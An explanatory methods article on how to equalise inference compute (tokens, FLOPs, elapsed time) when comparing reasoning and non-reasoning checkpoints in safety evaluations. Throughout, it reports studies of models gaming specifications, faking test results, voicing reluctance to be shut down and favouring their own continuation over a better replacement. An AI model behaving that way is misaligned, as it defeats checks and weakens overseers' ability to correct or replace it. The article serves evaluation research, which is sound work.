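# Defining equal inference compute when comparing reasoning and non-reasoning checkpoints

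## What is compared, and why inference compute has to be fixed

A large language model is a network of numerical weights that continues a text. Developers first train it on general text in a long pretraining run, which produces a base model, and then use shorter runs to shape how it answers. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, such as the weights before or after one of those later runs. Since late 2024, many developers have added a stage that teaches the model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A reasoning checkpoint has had this training, while a non-reasoning checkpoint has not and answers directly or after a short explanation.

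Safety researchers compare reasoning and non-reasoning checkpoints to learn whether reasoning training changed how the model tends to behave, for example whether it now deceives more or exploits loopholes in its instructions. But the reasoning checkpoint also does far more computation per answer. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of models that imitate individual survey respondents, thinking mode improved the imitation (in Qwen 3's best configuration the correlation rose from 0.504 to 0.590), but each prediction took 21 times as long in Qwen 3, 5 times in Gemma 4 and 3 times in Ministral 3. Because behaviour and compute changed together, an evaluator has to account for the compute before attributing the change in behaviour to the training.

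### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The network reads the prompt and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The software adds the new token to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a token limit. Each extra token requires roughly one more pass through the network, so inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model) grows with the length of what the model writes.

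A reasoning checkpoint writes a thinking block before its answer, as part of its ordinary output. For example, the prompt template for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, from Alibaba's Qwen team, already contains the marker that opens the block. The model then writes its reasoning, a closing marker and the answer. Qwen's sample code splits the output at the last closing marker, and everything before the split counts as thinking tokens, which many products hide from the user. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most queries and 81,920 for hard mathematics and programming problems, but considers 16,384 adequate for the model's non-reasoning sibling.

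Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the usual way to lengthen the reasoning block. The trainer picks a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with unit tests, samples several attempts, and scores them with the program. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the token choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. The reward need not depend on length, but attempts in which the model checks its steps and backtracks from mistakes are longer and tend to succeed more often on hard problems, so the average block grows.

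Output length can also grow before reinforcement learning, so a checkpoint from before that stage may already give long answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that output length dipped slightly during reinforcement learning and then rose gradually. Ai2's researchers think this is because the model had already learned to write traces of up to 32,000 tokens from supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked examples, and from preference training on better and worse responses.

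### A disposition is a rate under a policy

A disposition is the rate at which a model shows a given behaviour over a stated set of prompts when it is free to do otherwise. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often models take unintended actions that score highly. They noticed that checkpoints without reasoning training had more trouble making progress on the complicated tasks, which made cheating impossible. A model that cannot cheat is not free to do otherwise, so its low rate is a sign of incompetence rather than restraint.

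Everything an evaluator fixes at run time besides the weights is the inference policy: prompt template, reasoning mode, token limit, temperature, number of samples and the way of combining them. For a checkpoint c, a policy π and prompts x₁ to x_N, the disposition is

r(c, π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ P(behaviour | xᵢ, c, π)

In practice, the evaluator estimates each probability by running the prompt a few times. Running a set of weights requires choosing a temperature, a template and a limit, so the rate depends on both the checkpoint and the policy, and no r(c) exists. These choices affect the results. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same weights with reasoning on and off. Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten paired comparisons, including those where both modes spread their wrong answers over the same handful of options.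 A sentence like "reasoning training made the model more deceptive" is therefore shorthand for a claim about two checkpoints under two policies.

### Two questions

In a hypothetical comparison, a non-reasoning checkpoint fakes a test result on 10% of tasks and writes about 300 tokens per task. Its reasoning successor fakes one on 25% of tasks and writes about 6,000 tokens per task.

If the question is how each checkpoint behaves as people would use it, each one gets its own normal policy, and the answer is the difference r(c₁, π₁) − r(c₀, π₀), which is 15 percentage points. A company choosing which of the two to deploy needs this number, and equalising compute would make it wrong for that purpose.

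An evaluator can also ask how the two checkpoints behave when given the same amount of computation. This requires a matching rule, which specifies the quantity to hold equal between them, such as tokens or elapsed time. If C is the cost under that rule, the evaluator picks policies with C(c₀, π₀) = C(c₁, π₁) and compares the rates under those policies. The 15-point difference may shrink, vanish or grow, because it combines the effect of longer output with whatever difference would remain at equal length. This is the right question for a claim about how training changed the model's inclinations, although a good answer still depends on the matching rule.

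Both questions are legitimate. The common error is to run the first experiment and word the conclusion as if it answered the second.

### One longer chain or several short ones

The same amount of computation can be used sequentially or in parallel. With sequential compute, the model generates one longer chain, in which each token can build on or correct earlier ones. With parallel compute, it answers the same prompt several times, without access to its other attempts. Ten answers of 400 tokens and one answer of 4,000 contain the same number of tokens, but none of the ten has a line of reasoning longer than 400 tokens.

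Parallel sampling also needs a way to choose one answer from many. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer might be a set of unit tests or a second model, and its scoring criteria become part of the inference policy. Self-consistency draws n answers and keeps the most frequent one. It works well for answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, but poorly for free text.

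### Common practice: the October 2026 logic-task comparison

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four open reasoning models and three open non-reasoning models on 200 short logic problems. For each problem, the model must say whether a conclusion follows from a premise, answering yes, no or undetermined. On 120 of the problems, formal logic and everyday judgement give different answers. In standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation), for example, "you are obliged to tell the truth" implies "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie", but most people would reject that inference.

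On those 120 problems, the researchers compute a "formalist bias", which is the share of replies that follow formal logic minus the share that follow the everyday reading. It ranges from −1 to 1. It behaves much like a disposition, since a model that can apply both readings still has to favour one. The reasoning models favoured formal logic and the others did not. Olmo 3.1 32B Think scored 0.36 and Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored −0.14, while the Qwen thinking model scored 0.45 and its Instruct counterpart scored −0.45.

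Ozeki and colleagues say the two checkpoints in each Olmo and Qwen pair share a base model, which would make each pair a controlled comparison. The developers' documents only partly support this description.

| Reasoning model | Non-reasoning partner | Same size? | Same base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Yes | Yes, but the Instruct line starts from a Think checkpoint |
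| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Yes | Very likely |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | None | – | – |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | – | – |

The Qwen row needs a correction because the setup description names the reasoning model as "qwen3-80b-a3b-thinking-2507", where "80b" is almost certainly a slip for "30b". The result tables have 30b, and the "2507" suffix belongs to the 30B model. Qwen's 80B model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, has a different architecture and its own base model. It also has 512 experts (interchangeable sub-networks, of which only a few run for each token), while the 30B models have 128. Pairing it with the 30B Instruct model would match neither size nor origin. The 30B Thinking and Instruct models have the same 30.5 billion parameters and the same layout, and Qwen presents each as an update of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

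Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* lists Olmo-3-32B as the base of both the Think and the Instruct model, and both lines end in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 starts the Instruct fine-tuning from a Think model already trained to imitate long reasoning traces, rather than from the base. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists both the Think and the Instruct data sets. In a test at 7B parameters, starting from the Think model raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8, and the answers stayed short, with no remnants of thinking traces. The later reinforcement learning raised the 32B Instruct model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9.

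Ai2 calls the Instruct model a non-reasoning model, and it behaves as one in use. But it is a sibling of a reasoning model and was then trained to give shorter responses. Ai2 filtered part of its preference data so that the better response was never much longer than the worse one. The gap of 0.50 between Think and Instruct could therefore come from what the Think line gained or from the Instruct line's later training. Comparing a checkpoint with its direct parent avoids this ambiguity.

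Decoding settings can also differ between checkpoints. Ozeki and colleagues ran the non-reasoning models at temperature 0, set gpt-oss to medium reasoning effort, and left everything else at its default. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.7 for the Instruct model and 0.6 for the thinking model, so the study probably compared a greedy model with a sampled one. *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026), which tested eleven open models on the Chinese sexagenary calendar, found in a pilot that greedy decoding with thinking produced repetition loops, and used each model's released sampling settings instead. It would therefore be easier to match the settings by sampling from the non-reasoning model too.

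The prompts also differed. Ozeki and colleagues told the reasoning models to reply with a single word, and ran the non-reasoning models once with that instruction and once with a request to reason step by step. They chose the Qwen pair for a closer look at its reasoning because the traces had "moderate and comparable lengths", which is a fortunate property of that pair rather than a rule for matching length.

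These practices are acceptable by the standards of the field. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking and instruct models from the same families "wherever available", so some models have no counterpart. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), gpt-oss-20b runs at low effort with at most 4,096 new tokens, while another model has a limit of 24,576. That paper defines "with reasoning" as a setting because some replies under it contain no reasoning, including many from Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at low effort. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) records the length of reasoning plus response, in characters, for every item in both modes. This doesn't make the lengths equal, but it lets readers see how unequal the comparison was.

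Ozeki and colleagues chose their prompt settings "to reflect typical usage", so their comparison answers the first question. Their abstract also points to limitations in post-training, which is a claim about the second question. That claim may well be true, since the gap of 0.9 between the Qwen models is large. But their own data show that the prompt alone can move the score a long way and change which Olmo checkpoint is more formalist. A two-sentence instruction to judge by everyday intuition took Olmo Think from 0.36 to −0.50, below Olmo Instruct's −0.37. With an instruction to use strict formal logic, the two scored 0.86 and 0.84.

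### Why accuracy tolerates a loose match

Capability benchmarks have been run with mismatched settings for years, and the comparisons have mostly remained useful, because everyone agrees that higher accuracy is better and more reasoning usually raises it. Ai2's team knew that scores on AIME and on MATH, another mathematics benchmark, rise with response length. When *Olmo 3* Instruct candidates tied, they therefore gave more weight to benchmarks without that property, to avoid picking a needlessly wordy model. This bias is manageable because its direction is known, so a checkpoint that wins with fewer tokens would normally still win with more.

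The effect of more reasoning on a model's dispositions is harder to predict. More reasoning might give a model time to reconsider a bad impulse, or time to find a loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found more specification gaming after reasoning training in four model pairs. When they varied each model's reasoning effort, gaming rose in some environments and fell in others. All six models gamed more on average at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at higher effort in at least one environment. In a task about logging sales to reach a quota, more reasoning lowered the rate for the Claude models and raised it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest overall rate with no reasoning at all.

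The results on the logic problems are also mixed, on a small scale. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen Instruct moved towards formal logic (from −0.45 to −0.27), Llama 3.3 moved away from it (from −0.29 to −0.41), and Olmo Instruct hardly moved. So when a reasoning checkpoint games its tests more often while writing twenty times as many tokens, the evaluator cannot assume that matching the token counts would narrow the gap, because it might widen it.

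## Equal output tokens

The simplest matching rule gives both checkpoints the same number of output tokens. Tokens are easy to count and roughly track computation. But "the same number of tokens" can mean at least four things, and two checkpoints can look similar under one meaning and very different under another.

### Four versions of the rule

Let L be the realised length of an output, meaning the number of tokens the model in fact produced. For a reasoning checkpoint L = T + A, where T counts the thinking tokens and A the answer tokens. An evaluator can equalise:

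- the maximum, so that L ≤ B for both checkpoints, where B is a token limit
- the mean, so that L averaged over all prompts is the same
- the length on every prompt, so that L is the same for each prompt x
- the thinking tokens, so that T is the same while A varies freely

Giving both checkpoints the same maximum output length takes one line of code but does little to equalise how many tokens they write. The hypothetical pair of checkpoints write about 300 and 6,000 tokens per task. If both have a limit of 16,384 tokens and neither reaches it, the limit has no effect, and one still writes 20 times as much as the other. A limit of 1,000 cuts off the reasoning checkpoint after a sixth of its usual output, probably before it has answered, and doesn't affect the other checkpoint. Their output lengths become equal only at a limit of around 300 tokens, when the reasoning checkpoint has barely started.

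Real gaps in output length are also large. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the same Qwen-4B weights averaged 8,728 tokens with thinking on and 1,943 with it off. A shared token limit can also truncate only one side's outputs. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics with a limit of 81,920 tokens at every reasoning effort. At high effort 16% of responses hit the limit, and at low effort none did. If an evaluator scores unfinished outputs as free of the behaviour being measured, truncating 16% of responses would turn a true rate of 25% into a measured rate of 21%.

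Equal means are better, but they can hide a mismatch on every single prompt. In this deliberately extreme example, the evaluator has asked the non-reasoning checkpoint for long answers:

| Prompt | Reasoning checkpoint (tokens) | Non-reasoning checkpoint (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Easy 2 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean | 3,000 | 3,000 |

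If the behaviour of interest only occurs on hard prompts, the reasoning checkpoint has more than three times the tokens on those prompts. Reasoning models concentrate their tokens on hard prompts. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of cognitive task, found that token use rises roughly exponentially with prompt difficulty in essentially every model.

Equal length on every prompt would remove this problem, but two checkpoints rarely write the same amount. The evaluator must either force the lengths to match, which changes how the models reason, or keep only the outputs whose lengths happen to match, which biases the sample.

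Equalising only thinking tokens has the advantage of leaving answer length free to vary, since length can be part of the behaviour being measured. A refusal takes a sentence while a fabricated test report takes a page, so fixing the total number of output tokens interferes with the measurement. A fixed total also leaves the two checkpoints different amounts of room for the answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking makes up a median of 94.7% of inference cost in runs with reasoning enabled. With a total of 2,000 tokens, a reasoning checkpoint might therefore use 1,900 for thinking and 100 for its answer, while a non-reasoning checkpoint would use all 2,000 for its answer. Equalising thinking tokens is difficult because a non-reasoning checkpoint has no thinking block, so the evaluator has to ask it to reason step by step and then count everything before a marked final answer as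 thinking.

### Tokens that differ in size, and tokens nobody can see

The number of tokens in a text depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to route queries between models, found that Kimi-K2.5 used about as many input tokens as the GPT models for the same prompts, while Qwen-3.5-9B used about twice as many. A budget of 4,000 tokens would therefore cover roughly half as much of that text for the Qwen model. Two checkpoints from one base model normally share a tokenizer, so tokenizer differences mainly affect comparisons across model families.

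Models also differ in how much reasoning they fit into a token. Nous Research's mid-2025 study *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* gave several models a competition problem about apples on six trees. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on it, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The gpt-oss trace omits unnecessary words, uses little formatting and rechecks its result far less. If reinforcement learning has trained one checkpoint to write this concisely, it can fit more reasoning steps than the other into the same number of tokens.

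Hidden reasoning is a harder problem, because many vendors return only a summary of the thinking block. Nous Research detected this by comparing the number of characters each model returned with the number of tokens billed. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for text. Gemini models returned about 1. OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3, and their visible text did not grow as the reasoning got longer. The separate count of reasoning tokens was also unreliable. Anthropic's interface gave the length of the summary, and for some other models the count was higher than the total number of tokens, which is impossible. When a count failed its checks and the reasoning was hidden, Nous Research estimated the answer's length in tokens by dividing its characters by 3.1, then subtracted that estimate from the billed total.

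That method relies on the vendor's bill, which outsiders cannot audit when the vendor withholds the text. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) calculates what users would pay for additional answers generated on their queries and treats that amount as an overcharge. Even an accurate bill is a noisy measure of length. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research in which repeated calls with the same query varied substantially in cost. With closed models, the evaluator is matching billed amounts, so token matching is most reliable for open-weight siblings, where the evaluator can run the models and count the tokens directly.

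### How far apart natural lengths are

Nous Research mainly aimed to compare open and closed reasoning models. Its test set had five trivial knowledge questions (such as the capital of Australia), six mathematics problems and a group of logic puzzles. It sampled each model five times per prompt, set reasoning effort to high and chose questions that models could finish within 30,000 tokens.

Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. They averaged about three times as many on the knowledge questions, where Mistral's Magistral models used ten times as many as the closed models with the lowest counts. On mathematics and logic, open models averaged less than twice as many. The open gpt-oss models were an exception and used very few tokens.

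These figures are more than a year old, and there seems to be no like-for-like count for 2026 models, though newer measurements cover parts of the question. In *Switchcraft*, GPT-5-nano used reasoning tokens on 86% of queries and GPT-5.3-chat on only 12%, so reasoning-token use can differ as much between two models from one vendor as between models from rival vendors. The old ratios may well have changed, but their dependence on the task is more likely to have lasted, and it matters more for matching. An evaluator who adjusts prompts until two checkpoints write equally long answers to mathematics problems can't assume that the match will hold on questions about shutdown or deception, so the evaluator has to match lengths on the prompts that measure the disposition.

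### Selection by natural length

Letting both checkpoints write freely and then comparing only outputs of similar length can reverse the result. This method is tempting because it needs no forcing or special prompt.

Return to the hypothetical pair, which fake test results on 10% and 25% of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All outputs | Outputs under 600 tokens |
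|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning checkpoint | 2% (200 tokens) | 18% (400 tokens) | 10% | 10% |
| Reasoning checkpoint | 2% (400 tokens) | 48% (11,600 tokens) | 25% | 2% |

Among the short outputs, the reasoning checkpoint appears five times more honest. But all its short outputs come from easy tasks, where cheating has little benefit, while the non-reasoning checkpoint's short outputs also come from the hard tasks. Within each kind of task, the reasoning checkpoint is no more honest than the non-reasoning one.

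Refusals cause a similar distortion. A reasoning checkpoint that recognises a harmful request may refuse almost at once, so its short outputs contain an unusually large share of refusals. Matching on short outputs would make the checkpoint look more cautious than it is.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The Hot Mess of AI* when they sorted questions by how long models reasoned about them. Accuracy fell as reasoning length rose, and they acknowledge that sorting by length selects for difficulty. In another experiment, they used one model's reasoning length as their measure of difficulty.

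To fix this, they compared outputs within each question. They drew at least 30 samples per question and split them at that question's median length, so both halves covered the same questions. They measured "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from giving inconsistent answers rather than repeating the same wrong one. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

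Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A model may write more on one attempt because it has made a mistake and is trying to recover, so the mistake causes the extra length. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a related result from rejection sampling (drawing outputs and keeping those of a chosen length), where accuracy fell as the number of thinking tokens rose. This result doesn't show that extra thinking made the answers worse.

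Hägele and colleagues also requested larger reasoning budgets, which slightly reduced incoherence in every model they tested except Claude Sonnet 4. But when the length was left to the model, longer reasoning went with more incoherence. Only the requested budget is an experimental intervention, because the realised length is partly a result of what happened during the attempt.

### Requested and natural lengths in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*

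The most thorough test of both approaches is *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025). Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on tasks where they suspected that more reasoning would do harm.

In their controlled set-up, the researchers used a system prompt that gave a token budget, told the model it must use all of its thinking tokens, and included a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". Budgets for the Claude and open models ranged from 0 to 16,384 tokens. At 0, the researchers switched thinking off in Claude and gave the open models an empty thinking block. OpenAI's o-series models can't have their reasoning switched off and don't accept a numerical budget, so the researchers used the low, medium and high settings. They ran each condition three times.

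In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and mentioned no budget. The researchers drew five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then averaged all the shortest responses, all the second shortest, and so on. Like the median split, this keeps the mix of questions constant.

Every model wrote more when the requested budget was larger, but the relationship was not linear, and the researchers call the correlation modest. They therefore plotted each result against the average number of tokens the models actually wrote. For Claude, they estimated that number by running OpenAI's o1 tokenizer over the reasoning text. Saying that two checkpoints both had a budget of 4,096 tokens describes only the prompts, and the output lengths could differ widely.

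The choice of set-up changed the findings. One task lists an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, in both set-ups. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only in the natural set-up. On logic-grid puzzles, all nine models got worse with longer reasoning in the natural set-up, while in the controlled set-up four improved and the rest gave noisy results.

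Gema and colleagues suggest that explicit budgets may discourage aimless exploration. Selection within each question could also explain much of the difference, since the longest of five attempts at a puzzle is often the one that went wrong. This fits their reading of the traces, where the longest were full of second-guessing and repeated testing of hypotheses. The prompt's wording also mattered. For o3-mini, puzzle scores rose with length when the prompt required the model to use the whole budget, and fell when the prompt made this optional.

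### Survival Instinct and the other safety tasks

Gema and colleagues also used the controlled set-up to run 15 safety tasks from an older collection of multiple-choice questions. One task, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being shut down. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and plan to unplug the model, which must say whether it is okay with that. The score is the share of answers that accept shutdown.

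As reasoning increased, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 60% to 47%, o3's rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at around 71% to 72%. With thinking off, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having feelings on the matter. With a small thinking budget, it expressed some preference for continuing but treated the decision as a practical one. With 16,384 tokens, it described reluctance in emotional terms, often adding that the feeling might be simulated.

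The 13-point drop occurred within a single set of weights, so a difference in length alone could produce a ten-point gap between two checkpoints on this task. However, part of the drop may come from the zero-budget condition's different system prompt, which told the model not to think and to answer directly. The task also measures what a model says about shutdown, which may not predict what it does to avoid it.

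Most of the other safety results were flat or noisy, but o3-mini did worse with longer reasoning on a task testing preference for short-term rewards, and several models became less willing to accept beneficial changes to their objectives when reasoning was first switched on, then levelled off. The researchers focused on Survival Instinct because its trends were clear. Testing nine models on 15 tasks gave them 135 chances to find a clear trend, so the Sonnet 4 result is better evidence that reasoning length can shift a disposition than that it usually does.

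### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the Survival Instinct test on 2026 models. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses questions from the same collection, but it mostly tests models of the same generation and measures how consistent their answers are rather than which way they lean. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. This may help explain the older result, since the model's average may reflect inconsistent answers more than a stable preference for survival.

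A different test of self-preservation suggests the opposite. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) gave models benchmark scores for a deployed system and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged every case twice, once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommends keeping the deployed system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

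More reasoning lowered this rate. For gpt-oss-20b it was 69.8% at low effort, 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 76.6% and its Thinking counterpart 33.2%, a gap of 43.4 points. Run-time reasoning, rather than reasoning training, could plausibly account for that whole gap, because when Migliarini and colleagues turned thinking off in Qwen3-8B, a single checkpoint, its rate rose by 44 points, from 41.6% to 85.6%. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the models differ in size.

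This result is consistent with the one for Sonnet 4. Migliarini and colleagues test whether a model applies one standard from two positions, and comparing the scores carefully helps it do so. In Survival Instinct, the model has to state an attitude, and no calculation gives the right answer.

Other tests found weaker or mixed effects. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist and counted how often it rightly left the code alone. The rate rose only from 61.5% at low effort to 65.8% at the highest, well within the margin of error. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models prioritized protecting a subject over weighing the physical consequences. Several did so less often at higher effort, but no pattern held for all of them.

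### Which checkpoint a common budget favours

When accuracy is compared, a short common budget favours the non-reasoning checkpoint, which learned to answer in a few hundred tokens, while a long one favours the reasoning checkpoint, which learned to make use of thousands. With a long budget, the non-reasoning checkpoint is likely to stop early or pad its answer. The best length also varies among reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some families gain from long traces on hard problems and others do best with short ones at any difficulty, and it attributes the difference to post-training. Because training changes the length that suits a checkpoint, no single budget suits both equally.

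For dispositions, which checkpoint the budget favours depends on what the behaviour requires. To game a difficult coding task, for example, a model has to find a loophole and then build something that exploits it. A short budget can make the reasoning checkpoint look well behaved by stopping it before it gets that far. A long budget lets it finish, while the non-reasoning checkpoint may still misbehave rarely because it can't make use of the extra tokens. For this kind of behaviour, a short budget therefore favours the reasoning checkpoint and a long one favours the non-reasoning checkpoint, which is the reverse of the pattern for accuracy.

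Other misbehaviour is more like a hasty mistake that reflection corrects. The double standard that Migliarini and colleagues measured seems to fit this description, and dishonesty may too, since some experiments find that honesty rises with longer deliberation. In these cases, the reasoning checkpoint looks worst with a short token budget and best with a long one. For stated attitudes to shutdown, the effect depends on the model, as a long budget makes Sonnet 4 look worse and o3 slightly better. Where a behaviour stays about the same across budgets, as with GPT-5.4 mini's needless edits, roughly matching output tokens is good enough.

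An evaluator who can test only one common budget should therefore choose the one that makes the claim harder to support. For the claim that reasoning training increased gaming on difficult tasks, that is the shortest budget at which the reasoning checkpoint still finishes its answers. If the reasoning checkpoint games more even at that budget, extra length is a less likely explanation.

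## Equal arithmetic operations and equal elapsed time

The last token of a long chain takes more computation than the first, because the model has more earlier text to take into account, but a token count weights them equally. An evaluator who wants to equalise the computation itself can count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications behind an output, or can time the two checkpoints. Matching FLOPs gives nearly the same result as matching tokens when each checkpoint writes a single chain, but if one of them draws many short samples instead, the number of samples equal to one long chain varies widely depending on whether the evaluator matches tokens, FLOPs, memory traffic or elapsed time.

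### The cost of a token

A dense model uses all N parameters to produce every token. It multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total. Those two operations per parameter come to about 2N FLOPs per token, or about 2NT for T tokens.

Attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, costs extra. In each of the model's ℓ layers, the software keeps a key and a value (two lists of d numbers) for every earlier token. To produce a new token, each layer compares the new token's query, a third list of numbers, with every stored key, and then adds up the stored values in proportion to the resulting scores. Each of these two steps takes about 2d FLOPs per stored token, so across all layers the new token costs 4ℓd for every token before it. The first token has nothing before it and the last has about T tokens, which gives an average of T/2. The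 whole chain therefore needs about 4ℓd × T × T/2 = 2ℓdT² FLOPs for attention, and the total is

F(T) ≈ 2NT + 2ℓdT²

*Dripper* (2025), a paper on extracting the main text from web pages, reaches the same attention term by adding up the individual steps. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the equivalent cost of a single token as 2N + 4ℓds, where s is the number of tokens already stored. This formula omits small operations such as normalisation. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) also omits them but counts the final layer, which scores the vocabulary, as a separate term.

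Published totals are comparable only if they use the same constants. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes six FLOPs per parameter for each generated token, three times the usual figure for inference. Six is the usual figure for training, which also computes how to adjust each weight.

### One chain of 16,000 tokens or 16 samples of 1,000

Take a model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and an attention width of 5,120, and ignore the prompt for now.

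| | One chain of 16,000 tokens | 16 samples of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| FLOPs for the weights | 1.024 × 10¹⁵ | 1.024 × 10¹⁵ |
| FLOPs for attention | 0.168 × 10¹⁵ | 0.010 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total FLOPs | 1.192 × 10¹⁵ | 1.034 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sequential steps | 16,000 | 1,000 |

The single chain needs about 1.15 times the FLOPs, and attention accounts for all of the difference. An evaluator who matched FLOPs instead of tokens would allow the other side 18 samples rather than 16, which would rarely change a conclusion. The gap widens as the chain gets longer, and in this model attention uses as many FLOPs as the weights once a chain reaches about 98,000 tokens.

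The number of sequential steps differs far more, by a factor of 16, because the 16 samples can run side by side.

### Adding the prompt

Processing a prompt of P tokens takes about 2NP + 2ℓdP² FLOPs, and each generated token must also attend to the prompt, which adds 4ℓdPT in total. The software can process all the prompt tokens in one parallel pass, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains, so a prompt token takes much less time than an output token even though the arithmetic is about the same. Some papers, including *LEAP-LLM*, use 4ℓdP² for the prompt's attention, which counts every pair of prompt tokens, although in a standard model each token attends only to those before it.

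With a 10,000-token prompt, processing the prompt costs about 0.71 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs in the example model. The effect on the comparison depends on whether the 16 samples share this work:

| | Total FLOPs | Compared with the single chain |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of 16,000 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 16 samples, prompt processed once | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.93 |
| 16 samples, prompt processed 16 times | 12.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.9 |

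If the samples share the prompt computation, the single chain still uses slightly more FLOPs than the 16 samples. If they don't, the 16 samples use almost six times as many FLOPs as the chain, and a rule of equal FLOPs would allow only two samples.

Sharing requires prefix caching, in which the server keeps the processed prompt and reuses it for later requests. Caching doesn't affect the model's output, so an evaluator running open weights can turn it on. Someone who sends 16 separate requests to a vendor may not know whether the vendor reused the prompt. Reuse matters most for agents, whose prompts include a growing record of everything they have done. An evaluator who reports FLOPs for repeated samples should therefore state how many times the total includes the prompt.

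### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its sub-networks for each token, so N in the first term must be the number of active parameters. The attention term doesn't shrink when fewer parameters are active. If the example model activated only 3 billion of its 32 billion parameters per token and kept the same layers and width, the single chain would use about 2.5 times as many FLOPs as the 16 samples, instead of 1.15 times. The Qwen pair from the logic-task comparison are mixture-of-experts models ("A3B" in the name stands for about 3 billion active parameters), so token counts are a poorer guide to their FLOPs when one checkpoint generates a long chain and the other generates many short samples.

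### Within one architecture and across vendors

When two checkpoints have the same architecture, receive the same prompt and write one chain each, only T can differ, so equal FLOPs on a prompt means equal tokens on that prompt. If the hypothetical pair from earlier had the example model's dimensions, the reasoning checkpoint would use 21 times the FLOPs for 20 times the tokens, excluding the prompt. In the deliberately extreme table of easy and hard prompts, where both checkpoints averaged 3,000 tokens, average FLOPs differ by only about 5%. Counting FLOPs therefore adds almost nothing to a comparison of siblings, and it has the same problems as counting tokens, including truncation and selection by length.

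FLOPs would be more useful for comparisons across model families, where a token from a dense 70-billion-parameter model can require over 20 times as much computation as one from a model with 3 billion active parameters. But vendors of closed models generally don't disclose active parameter counts, layer counts or attention width, so outsiders can't calculate FLOPs, and their guesses could be wrong by a large factor.

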